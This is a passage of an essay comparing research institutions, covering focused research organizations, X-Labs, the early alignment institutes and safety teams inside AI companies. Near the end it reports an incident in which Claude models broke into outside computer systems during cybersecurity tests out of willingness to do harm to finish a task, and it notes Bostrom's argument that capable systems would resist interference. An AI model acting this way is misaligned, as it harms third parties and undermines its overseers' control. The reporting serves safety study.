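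The cost of being able to close things is that scientists will plan for it. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance each year that managers will end their programme (the figure is invented). The chance that a project of n years survives to the end is then

0.95ⁿ

or 90% for a two-year project but only 60% for a ten-year one. A sensible scientist would choose more short projects and publish sooner, which is the behaviour Janelia was created to avoid. Managers might then see more conventional research, conclude that the campus had drifted again and close another programme.

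HHMI could have reduced this danger by immediately ending recruitment for the two programmes but letting existing group leaders who passed their reviews complete ten years. Some laboratories would then have stayed open into the 2030s, and the fish project would have grown more slowly. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an institute that needs future recruits to trust its offer of ten years for a project with a 20% chance of success.

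## Focused research organizations and new independent laboratories, 2020 to 2026

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team, run like a start-up for a limited time, that builds one tool, dataset or method for a whole field. Everyone in an FRO knows from the start that the work will end, whereas the scientists who felt betrayed by Janelia's closures had expected to stay for years longer. Janelia's project teams do similar work on a permanent campus, and Japan's Fifth Generation project was an earlier and much larger attempt to build a chosen technology by a set date.

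### Too large for a university, too public for a company

The idea came from Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, where Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne were trying to start large brain-mapping projects but could not find support for teams of the right size. Rodriques proposed a new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 doctoral thesis. According to MIT (2025), Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same problem.

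Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, blamed incentives. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages the close teamwork that big engineering projects need. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to make something everyone can use for free. A cheaper way to measure proteins, for example, might help thousands of laboratories without earning its inventors much.

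They asked the next American administration to spend about $1 billion on 16 FROs. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and would close on a set date so that it could not drift from its purpose or become rigid.

Philanthropists acted before the government did. In 2021 Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches and oversees FROs. By December 2025 it had launched ten, and more than 30 philanthropic organizations had funded FROs, Marblestone said in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*.

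### From a bottleneck to a handover

For its first projects, Convergent looked for work that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. The largest such project would take 210 person-years, about a fifth of the "1,000 person-years" that Janelia's planners imagined. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, by Marblestone and Gamick, describes roughly this selection process.

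1. Find a bottleneck, a missing tool or dataset that holds back a whole field. Convergent's staff question scientists, run workshops and publish open calls, because busy researchers rarely sketch such projects unless someone might pay for them.
2. Drop any project that a university, company or government laboratory could do.
3. Recruit founders and raise as much of the budget as possible before starting, since it is hard to raise more halfway through.
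4. Build the tool or dataset, checking progress against measurable milestones.
5. Get it to users while the team still exists, for instance as free software or through a partner institution.
6. Find it a permanent home in a foundation, a public body or a company.

Marblestone and Gamick guess that science has 100 to 200 bottlenecks of this kind. Removing them all at $20–50 million each would cost $2–10 billion.

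### Lean

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. A small program called the kernel verifies every step, so a reader has to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem. This also makes Lean useful for AI, because a model can propose thousands of proofs and Lean will reject the wrong ones without a human reading them.

Leonardo de Moura created the Lean language in 2013, and mathematicians were already using it by July 2023, when the Lean FRO says it was formed. MIT's article on FROs is therefore misleading when it credits the Lean FRO with releasing the language, which Google DeepMind used in 2024 to reach silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

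The FRO contributed engineering work that few academics could build a career on. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura reports that in 2025 the team released 12 versions, replaced the compiler, added a tool that completes parts of proofs automatically, and made the editor's suggestions appear 3.5 times as fast. Lean would surely have survived without the FRO, and Amazon, de Moura's other employer, might have paid for some of the improvements. But Amazon would have had less reason to care about what mathematicians needed.

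Judged by its later use, Lean is clearly a breakthrough, and the FRO probably sped up its wide adoption in AI by making it faster and more reliable. The organization will be awkward to close, though, because software that other people depend on, unlike a dataset, needs maintenance indefinitely. The FRO's funders include the Simons and Sloan foundations, according to Breitner, who works there, and one of its stated goals is for Lean to support itself. But users may not want to pay for Lean when they can get it free, which is the same problem that made an FRO necessary.

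### Parallel Squared and E11 Bio

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the measurement of large numbers of proteins at once. Marblestone and Gamick report that the institute has described ways to run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In his interview, Marblestone called this a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance". By July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) had restated it as a 27-fold cut in the cost of proteomics.

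These claims are not equivalent. Running more samples at once saves time on an expensive instrument, but somebody still has to prepare each sample. Suppose instrument time is 80% of the cost of analysing a sample (an invented figure) and the new method divides that part by 27. The cost falls to

0.2 + 0.8/27 = 0.23

of what it was, so the analysis becomes about four times cheaper, not 27 times. That would still be a very useful gain, but whether it is a breakthrough depends on how many other laboratories adopt the method.

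E11 Bio, which Payne leads, wants to make mapping a brain's wiring 100 times cheaper. Its method, PRISM, gives neighbouring neurons different combinations of marker proteins, which helps software work out which fragments in an image belong to the same cell. By June 2025 the team had used it on part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and planned to release the data and tools within months. In December Marblestone said only that the new methods "could help" make it affordable to map a whole mammalian brain. The method works, but neither account shows that it has made mapping 100 times cheaper.

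### Forest Neurotech and the smaller results

In 2023, Forest Neurotech began developing a brain-computer interface that uses ultrasound. Most brain-computer interfaces need electrodes inside the brain, which damage tissue and reach only a small region. Forest saved months by getting early access to another company's ultrasound chip. Marblestone said in December 2025 that focused research organizations had already put new neural devices into human studies.

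In January 2026 two of Forest's co-founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, were named among the founders of Merge Labs, a company that also plans to use ultrasound. Merge raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* describes Merge as a spin-off from Forest, which will continue as a nonprofit.

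Convergent can fairly count this as a handover, since a company now has five times the largest normal FRO budget to develop the technology. But the company's funding weakens the claim that investors would not have paid for such work. Investors may have been willing to pay only once Forest had shown that ultrasound was promising, in which case the FRO did what its funders wanted. It may also be that these founders could have raised private money in 2023. How much of the technology stays open to other researchers also matters, because free access was the reason for using charitable money.

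Other FROs have released finished datasets and software. EvE Bio has published what Marblestone calls the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets. [C]Worthy, which studies ways of using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide, has made an atlas of how well adding alkaline material to seawater would work in different places. Cultivarium has software that uses a microbe's genome to predict what conditions it needs to grow. Marblestone lists the map and the atlas as successes but doesn't say how many scientists use them.

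### Where are the failures?

Neither Marblestone and Gamick's essay nor the December interview names an FRO that closed early, stalled or missed its goals. Marblestone and Gamick write in general terms about changes of plan, difficult fundraising and replaced executives, without identifying the projects. Marblestone says a few FROs have become new nonprofits, but does not name them.

Complete success would be surprising for a group of risky projects. If each of ten had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is

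0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

or about one in nine. Most of the ten have probably not reached the end of their terms, so some failures may still be to come. Others may have happened quietly, because an organization that must persuade donors to pay for the next FRO has little reason to advertise what went wrong with the last one. Denrell's warning about missing failures applies here even though the FROs are so new.

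Nearly all the evidence comes from people who invented, run or fund FROs. Marblestone told MIT that the first tools were concrete evidence that FROs work "because no other entity could have released these tools". In effect, he is claiming that FROs pass the deletion test, but he did not compare them with rival groups or with similar projects that failed to get funding. He also thinks FROs should be judged over about ten years, which for the first ones means 2031. Rodriques is more cautious, calling the FRO model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

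### What Convergent learned

Convergent says it at first modelled its milestones on those of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which writes exact numerical goals into its contracts. This worked badly because nobody could predict the right intermediate goals years ahead, and teams learned most from things that failed. Convergent also couldn't measure progress by revenue or number of users, as start-ups can. It now gives each FRO a fixed overall aim, points at which to consider abandoning the project, and short-term goals that the team revises several times a year. The Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans in September 2026 because its field was changing too quickly.

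Letting a team revise its goals every few months is probably better for research, but it makes FROs harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible change of plan from a failure. Convergent could largely solve this by publishing each FRO's original goals beside the revised ones.

Founders also needed more help with management than Convergent had expected. Some struggled to make big decisions quickly, release work before it felt perfect, or manage a growing team. Convergent now advises founders to have executive coaches and to hire people with industry experience early. Its staff sit on FROs' boards, deal with funders, and help replace leaders when necessary. An FRO needs founders who will do a lot of management, which Bell Labs and the Cambridge laboratory tried to spare good scientists.

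The third lesson was that a team has to get other scientists to adopt its tool, not just build a working prototype. To do this, it must find users and learn what they need, much as a company does with customers. Janelia had learned a similar lesson before it set up its project teams. Each of Convergent's FROs now recruits a committee of experts to help spread its results.

Rodriques also strongly disagrees with the common view among founders that secure funding lets them ignore publishing and funders, because both are sources of feedback. His position is nearly the opposite of Janelia's early promise of six years without having to publish. The difference makes sense if an FRO already knows what it is building and for whom. Perutz would have gained much less from talking to funders every few months while he worked on haemoglobin.

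Convergent has recruited people who had chaired university departments or helped found company laboratories, despite its early fear that good scientists would not join an organization that offered neither tenure nor shares. However, it has trouble matching technology companies' salaries for some senior jobs.

### X-Labs

The American government took up the idea in 2025. In August Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed 25 independent "X-Labs". IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* distinguishes institutes for basic science from focused nonprofits that build tools, which resemble FROs. That December the National Science Foundation (NSF) previewed its own version, called Tech Labs. In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

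| | Convergent's FROs | NSF's X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20–50 million in total | Up to $1.5 million for planning, then $10–50 million a year |
| Time | Three to seven years | 9 to 12 months of planning, then two or three years, renewable |
| Payment | As much as possible secured at the start | After NSF accepts each completed milestone |
| Product | A tool, dataset or method for a whole field | A new technology ready for private investors |

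An X-Lab could therefore spend an FRO's entire budget in a year. But the whole programme averages only $150 million a year, less than 2% of NSF's 2026 budget according to IEEE Spectrum's *NSF Experiments With New Kind of Science Funding*. Ten teams receiving the maximum for three years would use up all $1.5 billion.

NSF's original rules required teams to control their own hiring, spending, patents and research direction without a parent institution's approval. NSF later softened this requirement from a test to an "assessment", according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had long wanted to bet on teams rather than projects.

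The payment rules may work against that. During the planning phase, teams must agree on milestones for the next two or three years, which Convergent found difficult. They can renegotiate later, but NSF pays only for completed milestones. A new nonprofit without savings may therefore choose many small, predictable steps so that it can pay its staff. How well X-Labs work will depend on how readily NSF officials let teams change course.

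X-Labs also have a narrower purpose than FROs. NSF wants results beyond papers and datasets, and technology that private investors will fund further. EvE Bio and [C]Worthy, whose best-known products are datasets, might not qualify. Rodriques had hoped that federal money would support work far from any commercial use, where FROs differ most from what companies already do.

No X-Lab has produced results yet. NSF originally expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026 (Zhang, 2025, *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*). The planning phase was later due to start in December, but NSF's page for the programme listed no awards on December 3, 2026. By then NSF had chosen five topics: scientific instruments, quantum components, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. In late 2025 an official expected one or two teams per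 topic to get past the planning phase, but NSF has not committed to a number.

Pierre Azoulay criticizes institutes funded by large block grants, even though his HHMI study provides some of the best evidence for long, flexible funding. In his *Science* essay, as summarized by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative but warns that these institutes create their own hierarchies and concentrations of power. Under the grant system, scientists can move, apply to several funders and train graduate students. His criticism is consistent with his HHMI study, since HHMI gives long funding to scientists who stay at their universities.

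His point about power is stronger against a permanent institute than against an FRO that closes after five years. His point about training applies to both. FROs rely on professional staff rather than students, and in Waldinger's work on German universities, doctoral students benefited most from a good department. A country that moved much of its research money into FROs could end up with better tools and fewer people trained to use them. That danger is still remote at 2% of NSF's budget.

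### Episteme

Other new laboratories choose people first and leave the research problem open. Episteme, which has billionaire backers, aims to free researchers from bureaucracy. Rogers (2026), in *Bell Labs 2.0?*, compares it with Bell Labs and notes that this has historically been difficult.

Episteme would find it hard to match Bell Labs because it has no telephone network to supply it with problems and users. Its backers could also lose interest, as Paul Allen did in Interval Research.

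One advantage of an open-ended laboratory over an FRO is that it can pursue unexpected discoveries. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted FROs to hand such discoveries to outside researchers. Under that rule, Penzias and Wilson would have reported the strange noise in their antenna to other researchers and returned to their work on satellite communication.

### Which problems suit an FRO

Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build and why it will be far better than what exists. Work that an existing institution could do with more money probably does not need an FRO, and a general aim such as understanding a disease is too broad.

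Earlier cases help show the limits of the FRO model. Janelia's GCaMP6 sensor would have suited an FRO very well, because its makers knew what a better sensor should do and had users waiting. Determining the structure of haemoglobin would not have suited one, because in 1937 nobody could have said how long it would take or which method would work. Quantum gravity is an even worse fit, since physicists don't agree on what a solution would look like. A definite specification is necessary but not enough, since the Fifth Generation project had a clear goal and a deadline but still failed to attract users.

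### Proposals for AI safety

By this standard, only some work on AI safety fits the FRO form. Convergent's British programme provides the most concrete proposal so far. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, paid Convergent to look for FROs in ARIA's areas of interest, which include mathematics for safe AI. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won places on a six-month residency to develop their plans. One of the concepts was hardware-enabled governance for AI, which usually means building features into computer chips that let someone check or limit how others use the chips.

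Such hardware is a good candidate. Engineers can specify and test it, it needs a larger team than most university groups have, and chip makers may see little profit in it. The handover may be harder, because the hardware is useful only if manufacturers or governments adopt it.

The programme's goal was at least one British FRO, according to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025). In December 2025 Marblestone expected one or two in 2026 but did not say what they would work on. Convergent was also considering FROs on biosecurity, cybersecurity and controlling AI systems.

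The Lean FRO is the existing FRO closest to this work. Marblestone and Gamick hope that AI models will use Lean to prove that software is secure. Such a proof shows that a program meets a written specification, which works for rules that engineers can state precisely, such as "no user can read another user's files". Alignment is harder because nobody knows how to write down everything that an AI system's developers and users intend. An FRO could build better tools for studying that problem, but it would be a poor choice for a team that still has to define the problem.

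## The first alignment institutes, 2000 to 2024

The first organizations to work on AI alignment mainly tried to define the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, hired mathematicians to clarify what it would mean for an AI system to pursue the right goals. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) put philosophers, mathematicians and policy researchers in one office. Conjecture, in London, tried to run alignment research as a start-up. MIRI and FHI came to depend on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on risks from advanced AI.

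| | MIRI | FHI | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2000 | 2005 | Late 2021 |
| Money | $7.4 million spent in 2020 | £14.9 million in two grants, 2017 and 2018 | About $10 million raised in 2022 |
| Staff | 11 at the end of 2022 | About 40 at its peak | At least 22 in 2023 |
| Who chose the problems | Senior researchers | Individual researchers, within broad themes | The company's leaders |
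| What happened | Put policy and communication ahead of research | Closed in April 2024 | Dropped its first research agenda after eight months |

### MIRI and the mathematics of reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, according to MIRI (2024). For several years it mainly built a community of people who took the danger from AI seriously. It did not make research its priority until 2013.

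MIRI chose theory because nobody could yet experiment on AI systems like the ones it feared. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* expresses the hope that doing this work early would make aligned systems easier to design later. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2018), called the aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

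The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. By that standard, anyone who knows the definition of pi should be certain of every digit. People and computers have limited time to calculate, so it seems sensible to give a distant digit a one in ten chance of being a 7. Before this result, there was no good general theory of why that is sensible or how such estimates should improve with more thought.

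Garrabrant and his colleagues answered with an imaginary market.

1. For every mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be provable and nothing if it turns out to be false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability.
2. The traders in this market are all the strategies that a computer could carry out reasonably quickly.
3. The reasoner's probabilities are good if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

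Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for a long series of distant digits, and a tenth of them are in fact 7s. A trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 such statements makes

1,000 × $0.30 − 100 × $1 = $200

and can go on doing so forever. To stop this, the price has to move towards 10 cents, even though nobody has calculated the next digits. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices that no such trader can exploit, although theirs is far too slow to use.

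Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. It is a real theorem, but only a few theorists can do anything new with it, so it is at most a small breakthrough. It probably passes the deletion test, since *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. That may be partly because few academics thought it worth doing.

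### Research in private

In 2017 MIRI began a larger programme. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes a huge number of small adjustments to a network until it performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI hoped to find another way to build capable systems, one that would let people understand how they worked from the start. This required software engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI set out to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but had added only two by late 2018.

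It also decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained that an insight into how to direct AI systems might help other people make them more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. Some researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas for this reason, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares also thought explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders wasted time. He expected the policy to hurt recruitment and donations, and expected the institute to miss out on criticism from researchers elsewhere.

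Soares believed that small groups working in isolation had often produced deep insights. One of his examples was Michael Faraday. James Clerk Maxwell later turned Faraday's long notebooks on electricity and magnetism into a few equations. But Faraday could find out when he was wrong by experimenting with magnets and wires. MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, but Soares admitted that demonstrations were only weak evidence of their progress.

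In 2018, none of the leaders of MIRI's new programme expected it to end soon. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not find out either, so another group could unknowingly make the same mistakes.

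The decision came after a period during the pandemic when many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places. They felt that their research moved faster there. The biggest change of direction they credited to this arrangement was giving up on the 2017 programme. Living together may have helped them notice that they were stuck, but it did not give them a better idea.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now the institute's top priority. Its leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. They had also found the public and politicians more receptive than expected after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI continued some research, but its main aim was now to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy.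 She thought MIRI was still best at research, and that technical evidence for government advisers would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public.

### Philosophers, mathematicians and policy researchers at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with a three-year grant from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to take whatever work would pay. The European Union funded a study of the ethics of human enhancement, and later an insurance company paid for research on the models it used to predict catastrophes.

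FHI looked for important, neglected questions, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and then left them for others to pursue. Researchers did not have to teach and held very few planning meetings. Most had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg says the short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, because dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible.

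AI became a main subject by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, he argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference.

The mixture of disciplines was most useful for questions that no single department would have asked. Bostrom, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger can rise as teams learn more about each other's progress, which is not obvious without the mathematics. Armstrong also worked with MIRI on how to design a system that would let people correct it. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme on how governments and companies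 should manage AI, which became FHI's largest team. Its researchers proposed, for example, that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes FHI's smaller body of technical work on alignment. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Judged by its later use, the method is clearly a breakthrough, but Leike did the work elsewhere, so FHI deserves only a little of the credit. He later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a widely used test of whether models give true answers.

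### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. Much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then stopped them. Hiring senior people from other disciplines was especially difficult. FHI's staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it had taken to receive one small grant after both the funder and the university had approved it.

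In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organization, and many younger researchers went elsewhere. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Oxford has never explained the freeze in public. In its statement in the Oxford Times, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that FHI made an important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford suspended him for part of 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his apology for it. It concluded that the apology was sincere and that he did not hold racist views. The freeze began more than two years before the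 email became public, so the email can't explain it, and Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in the closure.

Two former FHI staff members put some of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager, wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Perutz also protected his research time in Cambridge, but he dealt directly with the head of the Medical Research Council, who believed in the work. Bostrom's faculty judged research mainly by papers in respected philosophy journals, while most of his staff were no longer philosophers. A comment on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* suggests that the institute had outgrown its surroundings.

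Interval Research closed because its funder lost interest. FHI still had a willing funder, but its host university controlled its appointments. A founder who accepts a university's name and premises should therefore settle who controls hiring and spending before the institute outgrows its host.

### Conjecture and the start-up model

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a company so they could raise money and expand quickly. It grew from four people to at least 22 in less than two years. Its researchers studied large language models directly, mainly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They published short, preliminary reports and dropped ideas that did not look promising. In late 2022 Conjecture switched to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in ways people can follow.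 Like MIRI, it kept many details private in case they helped others build more dangerous systems.

In 2023 two anonymous critics published a long attack on the company. They judged that all its public research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. They said its researchers made confident claims on weak or selective evidence, seldom tested their ideas further and had little supervision from experienced researchers. They also thought the company was wrong to expand before finding a promising line of research, because a large team is harder to redirect. They expected investors to push it towards products.

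Conjecture's leaders agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this in public. But they called the critique a "hit piece" that dwelt on their chief executive and on strategies they had abandoned, and they declined to answer it point by point. The critics softened their tone but replied that Conjecture had published too little about its new direction for anyone to judge it.

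A reader defended Conjecture by arguing that a laboratory looking for rare big successes will usually have little to show at first. That is true, and Perutz would have failed a test after 18 months. The critics answered that funders have to judge a team by something, and that $10 million and 20 people were a lot to commit on speculation alone. Perutz and Kendrew had started with a much smaller group, so it cost less to wait for their results.

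One of Conjecture's preliminary reports looks better now than it did to the critics. It described using a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The method spread widely after researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published work on it in 2023. Those researchers were already thinking along similar lines, so Conjecture probably brought the method forward by months at most. Lee Sharkey, the report's lead author, left after the company changed direction.

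### Founding a field and solving its problem

To found a field, people have to pose a question clearly enough for others to work on it and persuade them that it is worth their time, but solving alignment would require finding methods that work even for very capable AI systems. The Santa Fe Institute likewise helped create a field without finding the general laws its founders had hoped for.

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did a great deal to found the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work and reports that many leading researchers credit his writing with drawing them in. FHI claims a part in starting both alignment and AI governance, and the careers of its former staff support this. Others would probably have taken up the subject once language models became powerful, so the two institutes may have brought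 it forward by about a decade. That head start was still a large contribution, because it gave companies and governments people to hire when they began to worry about the risks.

Some of the attention may have done harm. In early 2015 Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Later that year he helped found OpenAI with Elon Musk, who had also recommended the book. If the early institutes' warnings encouraged people to build advanced AI sooner, that harm counts against G in the formula for net contribution, though nobody has estimated its size.

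The institutes' record on alignment itself is much poorer. In 2024 MIRI's leaders wrote that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed.

### Why the technical results were limited

A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, it was too early to conclude that alignment research would fail. But adding people would probably have helped only if they had brought different ideas. Shannon founded information theory almost alone, and Conjecture's rapid growth did not quickly improve its research.

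Isolation from working AI systems explains more. MIRI avoided the neural networks that came to dominate the field because it thought them too opaque to align. The most widely used results connected with these institutes, training with human feedback and sparse autoencoders, came from people who worked directly on such networks. However, these are tools for training and studying today's models, and MIRI would say they don't address the hardest part of the problem. Access to models was also not enough, since Conjecture had it from the start and still produced little.

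Lack of feedback affected all three, but MIRI most. A mathematician can check the proof of logical induction, but no experiment or calculation could show whether the result brought anyone closer to a safe AI system. Perimeter's theorists have the same difficulty with quantum gravity. MIRI then made the problem worse by withholding its work from the outsiders most likely to find mistakes. Publishing might not have saved the 2017 programme, but could have ended it sooner or given others something to learn from.

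The difficulty of the problem is probably the main reason the institutes did not solve alignment. AI companies have since put far more people and money into it, with daily access to the most capable models, and they have not solved it either. The difficulty also explains some of the lack of feedback, since researchers can't test a method on a system much more intelligent than people before anyone has built one.

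MIRI's turn to policy makes sense if its private research programme failed mainly because alignment is hard, since extra time would then help more than extra researchers. But if the programme failed because of secrecy and a narrow range of ideas, its failure is weak evidence of what other researchers could achieve.

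## Safety teams inside AI companies, 2020 to 2026

A safety team inside an AI company works on the alignment and safety of that company's models. It can test its ideas on some of the most capable AI systems, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could not. But the company decides how much computing power the team gets, what it may publish and whether it continues. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have such teams. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose.

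### What a team gains

Less than a decade ago, a university could afford to train a leading language model. By 2025, training one took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the publication Transformer, and developers kept their best models closed to outsiders. Even inside AI companies, some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

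Safety teams inside companies can also study real failures of their companies' models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for more cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

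No outside institute could have done that search, because none has the transcripts. But Anthropic noticed the missing batch only while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Without the outside review, the fourth incident might have stayed hidden longer.

Researchers inside a company can also get their findings used quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that, to improve safety, they slowed some of their reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. An independent institute could only have recommended the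 slowdown.

### What a team risks

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side, but that this was probably harder now. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances rather than research quality. People avoided projects that they did not expect to be allowed to publish, which makes the harm hard to see from outside.

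Companies also have an interest in how people interpret their models' failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. That explanation fits poorly with the two alignment problems Anthropic had identified, and the company later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

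The greatest risk to a safety team is that the company moves its members to more urgent work or closes the team. OpenAI tried to guard against this in 2023 by promising one team a large amount of computing power for four years.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the announcement. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of the previous alignment team joined the new one.

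The team's best-known paper appeared that December. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. The researchers imitated this by letting a weak model teach a strong one. They trained a small model on a task, used its answers, mistakes included, to train GPT-4, and measured how much of GPT-4's ability came through:

Share of the gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

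If a weak model is 60% accurate and a strong model trained on correct answers is 90% accurate, the gap between them is 30 percentage points. If the strong model is 75% accurate when it is trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half of that gap. These figures are invented.

Strong models usually did better than the weaker models that trained them. On language tasks, a model at the level of GPT-2 could train GPT-4 to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5 if the method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies train assistants. The researchers also warned that GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. Unlike MIRI's theory, the paper gave other researchers a problem they could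 study experimentally, but it did not show that anyone could supervise a superintelligent system.

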